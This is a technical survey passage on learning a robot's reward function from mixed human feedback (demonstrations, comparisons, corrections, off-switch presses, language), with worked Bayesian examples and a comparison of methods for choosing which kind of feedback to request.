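Each method so far learns from one or two kinds of answer. Someone who lives with a household robot may demonstrate a task, later push the robot's arm aside, and later still switch the robot off in alarm. All three actions depend on the same reward function, but the learner cannot directly calculate the reward of pushing the arm or switching the robot off, because neither is a trajectory.

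*Reward-rational (implicit) choice* (Jeon, Milli and Dragan, 2020) treats every piece of feedback as a roughly rational choice. To interpret it, the learner needs a choice set $\mathcal C$, which contains the options the person could have chosen, and a grounding function $\psi$, which turns each option into a robot trajectory or a probability distribution over trajectories.

The learner can treat pressing "off" as a choice between two trajectories, both of which it can score. Doing nothing represents the trajectory the robot was about to follow. Pressing "off" represents the robot's trajectory up to that moment, followed by standing still for the remaining time.

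### From a choice to a likelihood

With a choice set and a grounding, the Boltzmann-rational model gives the probability that a person with reward $r$ picks option $c$:

$$p(c\mid r,\mathcal C)=\frac{\exp\big(\beta\,\mathbb E_{\xi\sim\psi(c)}[r(\xi)]\big)}{\sum_{c'\in\mathcal C}\exp\big(\beta\,\mathbb E_{\xi\sim\psi(c')}[r(\xi)]\big)}.$$

Here $r(\xi)$ is the total reward of trajectory $\xi$. Jeon and colleagues derive this formula for a person who settles for a good enough option and falls short of the best one by $\epsilon$ on average. Many patterns of choice have the same average shortfall, and the Boltzmann distribution is the one with the highest entropy, so it adds no further assumption about the person. A smaller shortfall corresponds to a larger $\beta$. This is a reason to use the model when nothing else is known, but it doesn't show that people behave this way. A reviewer for NeurIPS,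 the machine-learning conference that published the paper, asked for experimental evidence of how well the model fits.

As $\beta$ grows, the likelihood turns into a set of hard constraints:

$$r(\psi(c^*))\ge r(\psi(c))\quad\text{for every }c\in\mathcal C,$$

where $c^*$ is the person's choice. If the reward is a weighted sum of known features, each constraint is a cut through the space of weights, like the cut from an error-free comparison. Larian, Lin and colleagues (2026), in *Multi-Modal, Multi-Environment Machine Teaching for Robust Reward Learning*, write demonstrations, comparisons, corrections and emergency stops in this form. Hard constraints are easier to compute with but leave no room for mistakes by the person.

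If the person gives several pieces of feedback, and each depends only on the reward and not on the others, the learner multiplies their likelihoods:

$$p(c_1,\dots,c_n\mid r)=\prod_{i=1}^{n}\frac{\exp\big(\beta_i\,r(\psi_i(c_i))\big)}{\sum_{c\in\mathcal C_i}\exp\big(\beta_i\,r(\psi_i(c))\big)}.$$

This version assumes each option stands for a single trajectory. Each piece of feedback has its own choice set, grounding and rationality coefficient, but all feedback shares one $r$, so a push and a comparison can update the same posterior.

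### One update

Suppose a robot has two candidate rewards for its owner, equally likely at first, and $\beta=1$. Under the first, the owner wants the robot to keep off the rug. Under the second, the owner wants it to take the short way across the rug.

The robot shows the owner a path around the rug and a path across it, and the owner picks the path around. That path is better by 1 under the first reward and worse by 1 under the second, so the owner would pick it with probability $e/(e+1)=0.731$ under the first and 0.269 under the second. The choice raises the probability of the first reward from 0.5 to 0.731, whereas it would have raised it to 1 if the owner's answers were error-free.

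Later the robot starts across a different part of the rug and the owner presses "off". Compared with standing still, continuing was worth −2 under the first reward and +1 under the second. The probability of a press is therefore $1/(1+e^{-2})=0.881$ under the first reward and $1/(1+e)=0.269$ under the second. Bayes' rule gives

$$\frac{0.731\times0.881}{0.731\times0.881+0.269\times0.269}=0.899.$$

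The order of the two pieces of feedback makes no difference to the result.

The owner could also have chosen to do nothing, so doing nothing would have been evidence too. If the owner had watched the robot cross without pressing the button, the probability of the first reward would have fallen from 0.731 to 0.307. That inference would be wrong if the owner had been in another room and had no choice to make.

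The multiplication can also count the same evidence twice. If the button sticks and the owner presses it again, a second factor for "off" would raise the probability from 0.899 to 0.967, although the owner has revealed nothing new.

### Eight kinds of feedback

Jeon and colleagues give a choice set and a grounding for each of the following.

| Feedback | Choice set | What an option stands for |
|---|---|---|
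| Comparison | The two trajectories shown | That trajectory |
| Demonstration | Every trajectory the person could have shown | That trajectory |
| Correction | Every push the person could have given | The robot's path, bent smoothly by the push |
| "Off" | Pressing the button or doing nothing | Stopping for the remaining time, or continuing |
| Language | Every instruction the person might have given | A random trajectory that fits the instruction |
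| Proxy reward | Every reward function the designer might have written | The behaviour it produces in training |
| Reward or punishment | Praise or scolding | What the robot did, or what the person expected |
| Initial state | Every state the person could have left the world in | A random past that ends in that state |

For comparisons and demonstrations, the grounding maps each trajectory to itself. The learner's inference depends on the alternatives. If two paths end at the same goal and only one crosses the rug, comparing them gives no information about the value of the goal, but a demonstration of the path around the rug does, because the person could also have shown a path that never reached the goal. The model of demonstrations that scores each action by $Q^*$ is a variant in which the options are actions instead of whole trajectories.

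The grounding for a correction is less obvious. Suppose the robot plans a path through five points and the person pushes the middle one 4 cm to the left. If only that point moved, the path would have a spike, which the person presumably doesn't want. Jeon and colleagues look for the path closest to the original that has the same start and end and passes through the new point. They use a measure of closeness that links neighbouring points, so the change spreads along the path. If the measure penalises differences between the shifts of neighbouring points, the five points move left by 0, 2, 4, 2 and 0 cm.

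The learner could also treat the new path as an improvement, meaning only that it is better than the old one. The chosen trajectory is the same, but the choice set contains only the old and new paths. Suppose the person never makes mistakes and their loss is the squared difference between the actual and ideal shifts of the path's middle point. The learner can then infer from the 4 cm push only that the ideal shift is at least 2 cm. If it instead treats the push as a correction, it infers that the ideal shift is exactly 4 cm, because the person could have pushed the arm any distance.

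People can also correct a robot without touching it. In *Environment Edits as a Corrective Signal for Reward Learning* (2026), the person can rearrange the scene, so a choice set that contains only pushes no longer covers everything the person might do.

When the feedback is language, the robot can avoid reading an instruction too literally by considering what else the person could have said. "Do not go into the water" is compatible with standing still, but someone who wanted that would have said so. Suppose the robot can stand still, walk around a pond to make a delivery, or wade through it. An owner who wants the delivery values the walk at 2 and standing still at 0, and an owner who wants the robot to stay put values the walk at 0 and standing still at 2. "Do not go into the water" allows both actions, so its average value is 1 for either owner. "Stay where you are" is worth 0 to the first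 owner and 2 to the second. With $\beta=1$ and only these two instructions available, hearing "Do not go into the water" raises the probability that the owner wants the delivery from 50% to 73%. Linguists model the same kind of reasoning with rational speech acts theory.

The average treats all trajectories that fit an instruction as equally likely. Another NeurIPS reviewer questioned this, because an instruction such as "prefer to avoid water" makes some trajectories better than others without forbidding any.

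Proxy rewards as a kind of feedback come from inverse reward design, which Mindermann and colleagues' method extends. In *Inverse Reward Design* (2017), Hadfield-Menell, Milli and colleagues give the example of Alice, who writes a reward function for a robot that she expects to encounter only grass and dirt. The robot then encounters lava. A lava penalty would have made no difference in training, so the learner remains uncertain about lava and avoids it if it plans cautiously. In one approximation, the learner treats Alice's function as $\beta$ demonstrations of the behaviour that the function produces in training. In *Simplifying Reward Design through Divide-and-Conquer* (2018), the designer writes a separate function for each training environment, and the learner combines them with the product rule.

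People give praise and scolding relative to what they expect, so the learner shouldn't simply add them up as rewards. In an experiment in *Interactive Learning from Policy-Dependent Human Feedback* (2017), online workers trained a virtual dog whose behaviour the researchers had programmed in advance. The same action tended to get praise if the dog had behaved badly before, and punishment if it had behaved well. Under Jeon and colleagues' grounding with $\beta=1$, a trajectory worth 1 gets praise with 73% probability if the person expected one worth 0, but 12% if the person expected one worth 3. This makes the feedback hard to interpret, because the learner usually has to guess what the person expected.

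### What the state of a room reveals

The initial state of the environment is also evidence about the reward, though nobody provides it on purpose. In *Preferences Implicit in the State of the World*, Shah, Krasheninnikov and colleagues (2019) consider a robot that enters a room where Alice has been walking around a fragile vase. The vase is intact, which would be unlikely if she didn't care about it, so the robot infers a penalty for breaking vases. In another test, the robot has no instructions but finds two apples in a basket that was empty earlier. It infers that Alice wants apples in the basket and harvests more.

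Shah and colleagues add up the probabilities of all the pasts that could have led to the present state. Jeon and colleagues average the rewards of those pasts first, then apply the Boltzmann formula. The results can be very different, although Jeon and colleagues call their version almost the same as the original. Suppose a state has ten possible pasts, one worth 0 and nine worth −10, with $\beta=1$. Before normalisation, the original method gives the state a weight of about 1, because Alice would almost certainly have taken the good route. Averaging gives a reward of −9 and a weight of about 0.0001, as if she had picked her route at random. The original seems the better model here, even though it doesn't fit the formalism exactly.

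Both versions depend on Alice having faced the relevant choice. In one of Shah and colleagues' rooms, the vase stood far from any sensible route between Alice's known starting point and her goal. It was in the robot's way, but the robot inferred almost no penalty for breaking it and walked straight through. Two simpler methods that penalise changes to the room avoided the vase.

### Three kinds of feedback for a robot arm

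Jeon and colleagues illustrate the product rule with a robot arm that has to move efficiently while keeping suitable distances from a person and a table. The reward has one weight for each concern, and the learner starts with 1,371 possible combinations of weights. The example uses the hard-constraint version of the rule, so each piece of feedback removes some combinations.

The designer first writes a proxy reward with three equal weights, which produces the right behaviour in two training environments. Many other combinations of weights produce the same behaviour there, but some of them lead to bad paths in two test environments.

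The robot then shows a path that takes a detour to stay close to the table, and the designer improves it. The new path is more efficient and farther from the table, which rules out rewards that sacrifice a lot of efficiency for closeness. This corrects the robot's behaviour in one of the test environments, but some of the remaining rewards still lead to a bad path. Finally, the robot asks the designer to compare two paths that trade off efficiency and distance from the table differently, and the designer picks the efficient one.

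After the comparison, several combinations of weights are still possible, but they all lead to the correct path in all four environments. The robot can stop asking questions because the remaining uncertainty doesn't affect which path it should take in these tasks.

The example shows how the constraints fit together, but it is weak evidence that a mixture of feedback works better than one kind. Jeon and colleagues knew the true weights and supplied perfect answers, and they didn't test whether three comparisons would have done as well. The robot also minimises a cost, while the inequalities are written as if for a reward, so the signs need reversing before the formulas are reused.

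### The product rule in larger problems

For demonstrations, the sum in the likelihood quickly becomes too large to compute. *MAVRL* (Baur, Metz and colleagues, 2026) trains a neural network that gives a mean and a variance for the reward of each action in each state. A second network estimates $Q^*$, which the likelihoods for demonstrations and stops require. The training objective adds together the log-likelihoods of all the kinds of feedback. The noise parameters determine how much a demonstration counts relative to a comparison, so the designer doesn't have to choose that weighting directly, but still has to set or learn the noise parameters.

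In a small grid, demonstrations gave confident estimates along the expert's path but uncertain ones for most other cells. Comparisons covered more of the grid but overrated cells that trajectories often passed through on the way to the goal. Ratings identified the goal and little around it. Stops marked the bad areas but didn't show where to go.

Baur and colleagues then optimised policies for the learned rewards. In the scores below, 0 is random behaviour and 100 is a policy trained on the true reward.

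| Test | Comparisons | Demonstrations | Ratings | All four kinds |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Grid with a cliff | 59 | 80 | 41 | 100 |
| Grid with sparse rewards | 80 | 95 | 59 | 100 |
| Grid with a trap | 78 | 47 | 60 | 95 |
| Lunar Lander | 48 | 116 | 57 | 94 |

The last column is based on more total feedback than the others. When Baur and colleagues kept the total equal, a single informative kind of feedback often beat a mixture in the grids, while mixtures matched or beat the best single kind in the continuous tasks. All the feedback was simulated, so these results don't show how well the method would work with inconsistent feedback from real people.

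The case for a shared reward is stronger than the case for collecting every kind of feedback. A common shortcut is to train a separate reward model on each kind and average the models, as Metz, Geiszl and colleagues (2025) do in *Reward Learning from Multiple Feedback Types*. In the grid with a cliff, averaging scored only 55. Separately trained models can differ in scale and potential shaping, so their average may not represent anyone's preferences. *Learning from Preferences and Mixed Demonstrations in General Settings* (2025) points out that a model trained on demonstrations first and comparisons afterwards may forget something that only the demonstrations revealed.

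### The choice of feedback as evidence

When people can choose how to respond to a robot, their choice of method may itself reveal something about the reward. Jeon and colleagues call this meta-choice. For example, pressing "off" gives different evidence about the reward if the person could also have pushed the robot onto a different path than if the button was the only control.

They model the decision in two stages. The person first picks a kind of feedback, then an option within it. The first stage has its own rationality coefficient, $\beta_0$:

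$$p(\mathcal C_i\mid r)=\frac{\exp\big(\beta_0\,\mathbb E_{\xi\sim\psi_0(\mathcal C_i)}[r(\xi)]\big)}{\sum_j\exp\big(\beta_0\,\mathbb E_{\xi\sim\psi_0(\mathcal C_j)}[r(\xi)]\big)}.$$

Here $\psi_0(\mathcal C_i)$ is the distribution of trajectories that would result from the person's second choice if they gave feedback of kind $i$. The learner multiplies this probability by the usual likelihood of the option.

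Suppose the robot is heading for the rug, where continuing is worth −2 to the owner and stopping is worth 0. The only possible push would send it through a flowerbed instead, which is worth −2 if the owner cares about the flowers and +1 if not. Both cases are equally likely. The owner presses "off". A learner that considers only the button learns nothing about the flowers, because stopping beats continuing by the same amount in both cases. A learner that also considers the push, with both coefficients equal to 1, raises the probability that the owner cares about the flowers from 50% to 79%.

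Jeon and colleagues tested meta-choice, which treats the person's choice of feedback type as evidence, in a grid with a goal and some lava. A simulated person could correct the robot or turn it off. In the first layout, every correction led through lava, so turning the robot off was best. In the second, a correction was best. In both layouts, a learner that used meta-choice ruled out more rewards than one that ignored it, and had lower regret in new environments. It became more confident in the first layout that lava was bad, and inferred in the second that reaching the goal was important because the person had not turned the robot off. The advantage grew with $\beta_0$ and disappeared at $\beta_0=0$, where the person picks the kind of feedback at random.

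The simulated person followed the same model as the learner, and this match favours meta-choice. In a further test, the learner assumed various values of $\beta_0$, with results averaged over 50 random rewards. A wrong value did little harm to the learner's beliefs if the person chose at least moderately carefully, but when the person chose at random and the learner assumed otherwise, its beliefs were far off and its regret was high. Jeon and colleagues recommend ignoring meta-choice for people who are poor at choosing between kinds of feedback.

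Effort is another reason for caution, since the owner may press the button because the robot is too heavy to push. If pushing takes 2 units of effort, the press in the flowerbed example should raise the probability only to 59%. Jeon and colleagues note that the model can include effort, but the learner has to know how much effort each kind of feedback takes. According to NeurIPS's *Meta Review* (2020), reviewers at first doubted whether the framework did more than reorganise earlier work, and meta-choice was one of the reasons they changed their minds.

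### What the designer still has to supply

The formalism turns a choice set and a grounding into a likelihood, but it doesn't say which choice set or grounding is right. Baur and colleagues give the stop button a different meaning from Jeon and colleagues. In their model, the probability of a stop at step $\tau$, if the person hasn't intervened before, is

$$1-\exp\Big(-\lambda\sum_{t=1}^{\tau}\rho^{\tau-t}\Delta_t\Big),$$

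where $\Delta_t$ is how much worse the robot's action at step $t$ was than the best one, $\lambda$ is the person's strictness, and $\rho$ makes older mistakes count for less. Suppose a robot wanders around for a minute, finally turns towards the goal, and the person stops it there. Under Jeon and colleagues' grounding, the press suggests that the path to the goal was bad. Under Baur and colleagues' model, it suggests that the wandering was. The press alone can't show which is right, and a designer who guesses wrongly could teach the robot to avoid the goal.

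Even with demonstrations, the designer must decide which alternatives to compare them with. The formalism compares each demonstration with every trajectory the person could have shown, but there are too many to list. Metz and colleagues instead treat a demonstration as preferred to random behaviour, because this worked better in their experiments than comparing it with other imperfect behaviour. Their choice set is therefore based on what makes training work and has little to do with what the person considered.

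A more basic objection is that the same person may choose differently when tired, frightened or misinformed. *AI Alignment with Changing and Influenceable Reward Functions* (2024) argues that a learner which attributes every choice to a single reward will mix these influences into the reward it learns. Fitting a separate $\beta$ for each kind of feedback, as *The Effect of Modeling Human Rationality Level on Learning Rewards* (2022) recommends, helps with differences in noise but doesn't tell the learner which options the person noticed. In an example from *Choice Set Misspecification in Reward Inference* (Freedman, Shah and Dragan, 2021), a shopper buys an expensive packet of peanuts without having seen a cheaper one, and the robot concludes that the shopper likes to pay more.

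## Choosing which kind of feedback to ask for

Once each kind of feedback has a likelihood, the learner can calculate how much it expects to learn from a demonstration, a comparison or a correction. It can weigh that against the effort each one takes before choosing which to ask for.

### One scale for every kind of question

Jeon and colleagues propose choosing the kind of feedback by information gain about the reward. If $b$ is the learner's current posterior, it asks for the kind

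$$i^*=\arg\max_i\;\mathbb E_{r\sim b,\;c_i\sim p(\cdot\mid r)}\left[\log\frac{p(c_i\mid r)}{\mathbb E_{r'\sim b}[p(c_i\mid r')]}\right].$$

Here $c_i$ is the option that a person with reward $r$ picks when giving feedback of kind $i$. This score is the Reward-EIG score with the person's choice in place of a trajectory. Each kind usually covers many queries, such as all pairs of trajectories, so the learner first finds the best query of each kind and then compares these best queries across kinds.

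Suppose a robot has to wash up. Putting the pans in the dishwasher is worth 2 more than washing them by hand if the owner doesn't mind, and 4 less if the owner does, and the two cases are equally likely. The robot also doesn't know which of eight equally likely cupboard arrangements the owner prefers. The owner can either demonstrate how to fill the cupboard or choose the better of two clips of the robot washing up, one with the pans in the dishwasher and one without. If the owner never makes mistakes, the demonstration gives 3 bits of information and the comparison gives 1, so a robot that picks the most informative feedback asks for the demonstration.

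Demonstrations often have this advantage because there are so many possible answers. Noise can reverse it. An owner who picked the right clip only 80% of the time would provide 0.28 bits instead of 1, and a clumsy demonstrator also provides less information. If the learner has the wrong rationality coefficient for one kind of feedback, it may therefore ask for the wrong kind.

### Accounting for effort

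The demonstration also takes more of the owner's time, say 6 minutes instead of 1.5. Jeon and colleagues note that such costs would be easy to include, but give no formula. Bıyık and colleagues subtract the cost $c(q)$ of a query from its information gain and choose

$$\max_q\;\mathrm{IG}_\theta(q)-c(q).$$

Fitzgerald, Koppol and colleagues, in *INQUIRE* (2022), divide instead. They take the best query $q_i$ of each kind, with a cost $\lambda_i$ for that kind, and choose

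$$\max_i\;\frac{\mathrm{IG}_\theta(q_i)}{\log\lambda_i}.$$

These rules can disagree about the dishwasher, as can a simple ratio of bits to minutes.

| Score | Demonstration | Comparison |
|---|---|---|
| Information gain (bits) | 3 | 1 |
| Bits, minus 0.4 per minute | 0.6 | 0.4 |
| Bits, minus 0.5 per minute | 0 | 0.25 |
| Bits per minute | 0.5 | 0.67 |
| Bits divided by the log of the seconds | 0.51 | 0.22 |
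| Bits divided by the log of the minutes | 1.67 | 2.47 |

To subtract the owner's time from the information gained, the designer has to decide how many bits a minute of that time is worth. Here the choice changes at about 0.44 bits per minute, and the designer can't tell from the problem whether the right value is higher or lower. Comparing kinds of feedback by bits per minute doesn't require this value, and it suits an owner who has set aside a fixed amount of time.

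Dividing by the logarithm of the cost makes the choice depend on whether the designer measures time in seconds or minutes, as the last two rows show. A cost of exactly 1 makes the score undefined, and a smaller cost makes it negative. Fitzgerald and colleagues avoid those two problems by using costs of 20 for a demonstration, 15 for a correction, 10 for a comparison and 5 for a yes-or-no verdict. But the logarithm shrinks the fourfold difference between a demonstration and a verdict to a factor of 1.86, and multiplying all the costs by ten would shrink it further, to 1.35. Dividing by the cost itself would make the costs count in proportion.

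Questions of the same kind can also differ in how much they burden the person. Bıyık and colleagues suggest measuring this burden by the time an answer takes, or by the number of similar questions the person has already seen. In one experiment they assigned a lower burden to a comparison when its two trajectories differed mainly in one feature, because people may find it easier to see what such a question is about.

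Sometimes a person cannot give a certain kind of feedback. In *Multi-class Generalized Binary Search for Active Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, Melo and Lopes give the example of a user who has trouble finding the way through a maze, and so cannot demonstrate the route, but can let the agent explore and reward it for getting out. They therefore discuss how a learner that asks for the right action in well-chosen states could also use information about rewards.

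### When demonstrations stop helping

Jeon and colleagues tested the choice between demonstrations and comparisons in eight gridworlds of 25 by 25 cells, four for learning and four for testing. The reward was a weighted sum of the red, green and blue values of a cell's colour. The learner made ten queries and could ask about ten pairs of start and goal in each learning world. They averaged the results over 50 true rewards.

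Demonstrations narrowed the feasible set quickly at first, then barely at all. Comparisons worked more slowly but eventually narrowed it further. A learner that could ask for either had lower average and maximum regret in the test worlds than one limited to demonstrations, and needed fewer queries than one limited to comparisons. It did best by asking for demonstrations early, when it knew little, and comparisons later.

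This is probably because error-free demonstrations provide no new information once all the remaining rewards have the same best route for every available start and goal. Comparing two worse routes can still distinguish between those rewards, as with Alice's flights, and the difference may matter in a world with other colours along the way.

In the experiment, the learner treated answers as hard constraints and chose the query that would leave the smallest feasible set, a form of volume removal. It scored a demonstration by the average remaining size over the possible answers, and a comparison by the size after the less helpful answer. The caption to the results describes the method as using the information-gain formula, but the experiment did not use it.

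These rules can choose different kinds of feedback. Suppose a demonstration would show one common route with 75% probability and each of 25 rare routes with 1% probability. On average it would leave 56.5% of the feasible set, while a comparison that splits the set evenly would leave 50%, so volume removal picks the comparison. Information gain picks the demonstration, because it gives 1.97 bits and the comparison gives only 1. The learner's scoring was also biased against comparisons, because it scored one that splits the set 60 to 40 as leaving 60%, when the average is 52%.

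The experiment is therefore good evidence that the most useful kind of feedback changes as learning proceeds, at least when answers are perfect and there are three features. It doesn't show how well the information-gain rule switches between kinds of feedback when people make mistakes. Jeon and colleagues used regret only to judge the result, not to choose the queries.

### Fixing the order in advance

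A designer can build in this order without scoring the kinds against each other. Bıyık and colleagues' method, DemPref, first collects demonstrations, which the person gives without any prompting from the robot. It then chooses comparisons actively. With trajectory features $\Phi$ and a rationality coefficient $\beta_D$ for demonstrations, the belief before the first comparison is

$$b_0(\theta)\propto p(\theta)\exp\Big(\beta_D\,\theta\cdot\sum_{\tau\in\mathcal D}\Phi(\tau)\Big),$$

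where $\mathcal D$ is the set of demonstrations. This formula leaves out the sum over the trajectories that the person could have shown instead. If every possible path took a robot's arm high above the table, a demonstration would still make it seem more likely that the person wants the arm high. A small $\beta_D$ limits the harm, and Bıyık and colleagues used 0.02 in most of their experiments.

They also give a theorem in favour of asking for the demonstration before the comparisons. A demonstration that the robot has no part in choosing provides the same information whether it comes early or late. But a comparison can be more informative if the robot chooses it after seeing the demonstration, because the robot then knows more about what remains uncertain. The argument is sound for one comparison. For a series, the proof also assumes that comparisons chosen greedily after the demonstration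 give at least as much total information as the series chosen without it. Greedy selection doesn't guarantee this.

Bıyık and colleagues gave a simulated learner one demonstration and 15 comparisons in four tasks, with 100 runs of each. The learned weights were slightly but consistently closer to the true ones when the demonstration came first. Having a demonstration at all mattered more than the order. In driving, Lunar Lander and a simulated reaching task, a learner given only comparisons needed 20 to 35 questions to do as well as a learner given one demonstration and ten questions.

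In the reaching task, the robot learned more slowly with three demonstrations than with one, though still faster than with none. Good demonstrations are harder to give in this task, and several poor ones can lead the robot to assign high probability to the wrong weights, which the comparisons then have to correct.

Bıyık and colleagues also tested DemPref on a real Fetch, a mobile robot with a seven-jointed arm. Fifteen people taught it to reach a goal while avoiding a block and keeping its hand low. Each person used both Bayesian IRL, with five demonstrations, and DemPref, with one demonstration and 15 comparisons. The robot then performed the task in a different layout. The participants judged that it did better after DemPref, and would rather use DemPref again.

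The demonstrations were hard to give because people had to steer the arm from a keyboard. After IRL, the robot sometimes made no attempt to reach the goal, because it had learned to avoid the block so strongly that it stayed away when the block was closer than before. But people did not find DemPref easier to use. The robot took about 45 seconds to produce each question, or about 11 minutes for all 15. This version of DemPref also chose its questions by volume removal, which tends to make them harder to answer.

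The study supports replacing some demonstrations with comparisons when a robot is hard to steer. No group used comparisons alone, so the study doesn't show how much the one demonstration contributed. The theorem doesn't establish which kind of feedback should come first if the robot can choose its demonstrations as well as its comparisons. Bıyık and colleagues say the best order may then depend on how informative each kind is and how much effort it takes.

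### Choosing again at every step

INQUIRE makes that choice before every question. It can ask for a demonstration, a comparison, a correction or a yes-or-no verdict on one trajectory. The robot starts from whatever state it happens to be in and samples trajectories made of random actions. It interprets each answer as accepting a set of trajectories $c^+$ and rejecting a set $c^-$:

$$p(c\mid\theta)=\frac{\sum_{\tau\in c^+}e^{\beta R_\theta(\tau)}}{\sum_{\tau\in c^+\cup c^-}e^{\beta R_\theta(\tau)}}.$$

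A person who gives a demonstration accepts one trajectory and rejects all the others. In a comparison, they accept one of two trajectories, and in a correction, they accept the new trajectory over the robot's own. They answer "yes" to accept the trajectory the robot showed and reject the rest, or "no" to do the opposite. The likelihoods for all four kinds of feedback use the same exponentials, so the robot can compute these once for each trajectory and each sampled reward, then reuse them for every kind of question.

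This makes the search fast, but the formula doesn't always put the kinds of feedback on the same scale. If the robot's path and three possible corrections are all equally good, each correction gets a probability of 0.5, so the three probabilities add up to 1.5. The formula for corrections in the paper's main text doesn't rescale these values, so it can overstate what a correction would reveal. The model also treats a "yes" exactly like a demonstration of the same trajectory, although a person might approve of anything that is good enough. Fitzgerald and colleagues' simulated teacher said yes to any trajectory above a threshold.

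Fitzgerald and colleagues tested INQUIRE in four simulated domains: estimating a list of eight parameters, controlling a linear system, landing a spacecraft and arranging toppings on a pizza. In the three domains that allowed demonstrations, the robot asked for one first and then for comparisons, though in the landing task it occasionally asked for another demonstration. In parameter estimation, which didn't allow demonstrations, it asked for corrections for the first 14 to 18 questions and then for comparisons. When the researchers included the costs, the robot asked for many more yes-or-no verdicts, sometimes at the start and sometimes later.

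Over 20 questions, INQUIRE learned better on average than DemPref and than methods limited to one kind of feedback. Its advantage was clearest when the robot had to ask every question from the same state. A second demonstration from the same state is often nearly identical to the first, so a robot limited to demonstrations soon learns little more, and two of DemPref's three demonstrations added little. When the robot faced a new state each time, demonstrations remained useful for longer and choosing the kind of feedback mattered less.

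The comparison with DemPref doesn't isolate the benefit of choosing the kind of feedback at every step. DemPref picked its comparisons by volume removal and INQUIRE by information gain, which was the better rule even for comparisons alone. INQUIRE's own choices also came close to a fixed plan of one demonstration followed by comparisons. A designer who used that plan with information gain might get most of the benefit, but Fitzgerald and colleagues didn't test it.

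The simulated teacher was also nearly ideal. Fitzgerald and colleagues used $\beta=20$ for every kind of feedback, while a real person might be reliable in comparisons and poor at demonstrations. They point out that a poor demonstration may still show a workable route, but a mistaken "yes" or "no" means the opposite of what the person intended. The amounts of effort they assigned to each kind of feedback were also only examples, so the results don't establish how much real effort the method would save.

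### More kinds are not always better

Choosing among kinds of feedback can help only if the learner can learn different things from them. Metz and colleagues compared six kinds on a much larger scale, using simulated feedback in ten environments: six MuJoCo locomotion tasks, one robot-arm task and three driving tasks. The kinds were ratings from 1 to 10, comparisons, demonstrations, corrections, descriptions and comparisons between descriptions. A description gives the average reward of a small group of similar states and actions. The learner received 10,000 items of one kind, without choosing the kind or the items. It trained a neural reward model on them and then a policy on that model.

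Descriptions and comparisons between descriptions generally led to the best policies, although demonstrations did best with the swimming robot. In three environments, some kinds of feedback produced policies that matched the expert. In others, including those with the swimming robot and a four-legged robot, policies trained on learned rewards did much worse than policies trained on the true reward. Descriptions unsurprisingly did well, because each one gives a value of the reward almost directly. Few people could give such values for thousands of groups of joint angles and speeds, and Metz and colleagues acknowledge that descriptions would be hard to collect.

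Metz and colleagues also tested smaller sets of feedback and noisy feedback, which matters when the person's time is short or their answers are unreliable. With fewer items, comparisons kept more of their performance than ratings and descriptions did. That test may be unfair to ratings and descriptions, because the smaller sets came from groups and rating scales built from all the data. When the researchers added noise, descriptions kept the most agreement with the true reward, while ratings and comparisons lost more. Moderate noise sometimes improved the policies learned from corrections. The researchers suspect that it made the reward model rely less on pairs that were almost equally good.

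Averaging all six reward models matched the best single kind of feedback in HalfCheetah, a running task, but did no better than the average single kind in Walker2d, a walking task. Giving less weight to uncertain models didn't fix this. In an earlier trial with HalfCheetah and feedback on single steps, every pair of kinds that excluded corrections did better than either kind alone. Corrections were the weakest kind in that trial, and mixtures that included them did worse.

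A useful mixture therefore depends on leaving out the kinds of feedback that don't help, which a learner would have to recognise without seeing the final scores. Baur and colleagues also found that, with equal amounts of feedback, a single informative kind often beat a mixture in their small grids. The case for mixing is strongest when one kind stops being informative, as demonstrations did in Jeon and colleagues' gridworlds and in INQUIRE's fixed states.

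### Scoring a kind of feedback by the decision

Jeon and colleagues' formula, INQUIRE and DemPref all score questions by what they reveal about the reward. In the dishwasher example, this leads the robot to ask for the demonstration about the cupboard, even if its only task today is the washing-up. The demonstration has no value for that task, while the comparison has an expected value of 1, because half the time the robot learns that it can put the pans in the machine, which gains it 2.

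The formula for value of information requires only a likelihood for each answer, so it applies to every kind of feedback. It also makes effort easier to include, because the designer can express both the improvement and the effort in units of reward. If each minute of the owner's time counts as a loss of 0.2, the comparison has a net value of 0.7 and the demonstration −1.2. Subtracting an effort penalty from information gain instead values every bit equally, including bits that can't affect any decision.

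Fitzgerald and colleagues mention 2018 work by Bullard, Thomaz and Chernova on "decision-theoretic" strategies for choosing among demonstrations, labels and questions about features. Such a strategy weighs a question's benefits against its drawbacks, but the benefit can still be information rather than a better policy. Lindner and colleagues' IDRL comes closer to what the dishwasher needs. It scores any question by what the answer reveals about the difference between plausible policies, so it could choose between asking for a rating and asking for a comparison, but their experiments used only one kind of question at a time.

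Metz and colleagues found that the correlation between a learned reward and the true one was a poor guide to how well the resulting policy performed. In Humanoid, a simulated human body, demonstrations gave a reward that correlated weakly with the true one but led to nearly expert behaviour. With the four-legged robot, the correlation was high but the policies were poor. Some of this may be due to the difficulty of training a policy rather than to the feedback. Even so, a learner that picks the kind of feedback that gives the most accurate reward could pick one that leads to worse behaviour.

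The main obstacle to using the value of the decision is computing it, especially for demonstrations, which have so many possible answers. Information about the best policy is again a substitute that takes less computation. In the dishwasher example, the demonstration gives 0 bits about the best way to wash up and the comparison gives 1 bit.

The answer also depends on which tasks the designer includes. Suppose the robot will later fill the cupboard too, and each wrong arrangement loses 1. A robot that guesses among the eight arrangements, and never learns whether it was right, loses 0.875 on average each time. The demonstration takes owner time valued at 1.2, so it is worth asking for if the robot will fill the cupboard at least twice.

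## Checking the assumptions about the person who answers

Every method for choosing questions relies on a model of how people answer. If the model is wrong, the learner misreads the answers and may also ask the wrong questions. Suppose a learner considers two rewards equally likely and asks the person to compare options A and B. One reward favours A by 1, and the other favours B by 1. If the learner assumes Boltzmann noise with parameter $\beta$, an answer of A gives odds of $e^{\beta}$ to 1 for the reward that favours A, which is 2.7 to 1 if $\beta=1$ and 148 to 1 if $\beta=5$.

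If the learner assumes $\beta=5$ and stops once it is 95% sure, it stops after one answer. But if the person's $\beta$ is 1, that answer is wrong 27% of the time. A learner that assumed $\beta=1$ would keep asking questions of this kind until one option led by three answers. That takes about six questions on average and gives the wrong result 5% of the time.

### Overrating the person

*The Effect of Modeling Human Rationality Level on Learning Rewards*, by Gaurav Ghosal, Matthew Zurek and colleagues, measures the harm from a wrong $\beta$ in grids of coloured cells. The learner first estimated $\beta$ from five pieces of feedback that simulated people gave for each of four known rewards. The simulated people then gave five more for an unknown reward. When they were very noisy, using the estimated $\beta$ led to much lower regret than a default of 1, and about the same regret as using the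 true value.

Setting $\beta$ too high did more harm than setting it too low. If a person mistakenly picks an option whose reward is 1 lower than another's, the probability of that choice under the true reward is at most $e^{-\beta}$. This bound is 0.37 for $\beta=1$ but 0.007 for $\beta=5$, so with a high $\beta$ a single mistake can almost rule out the true reward.

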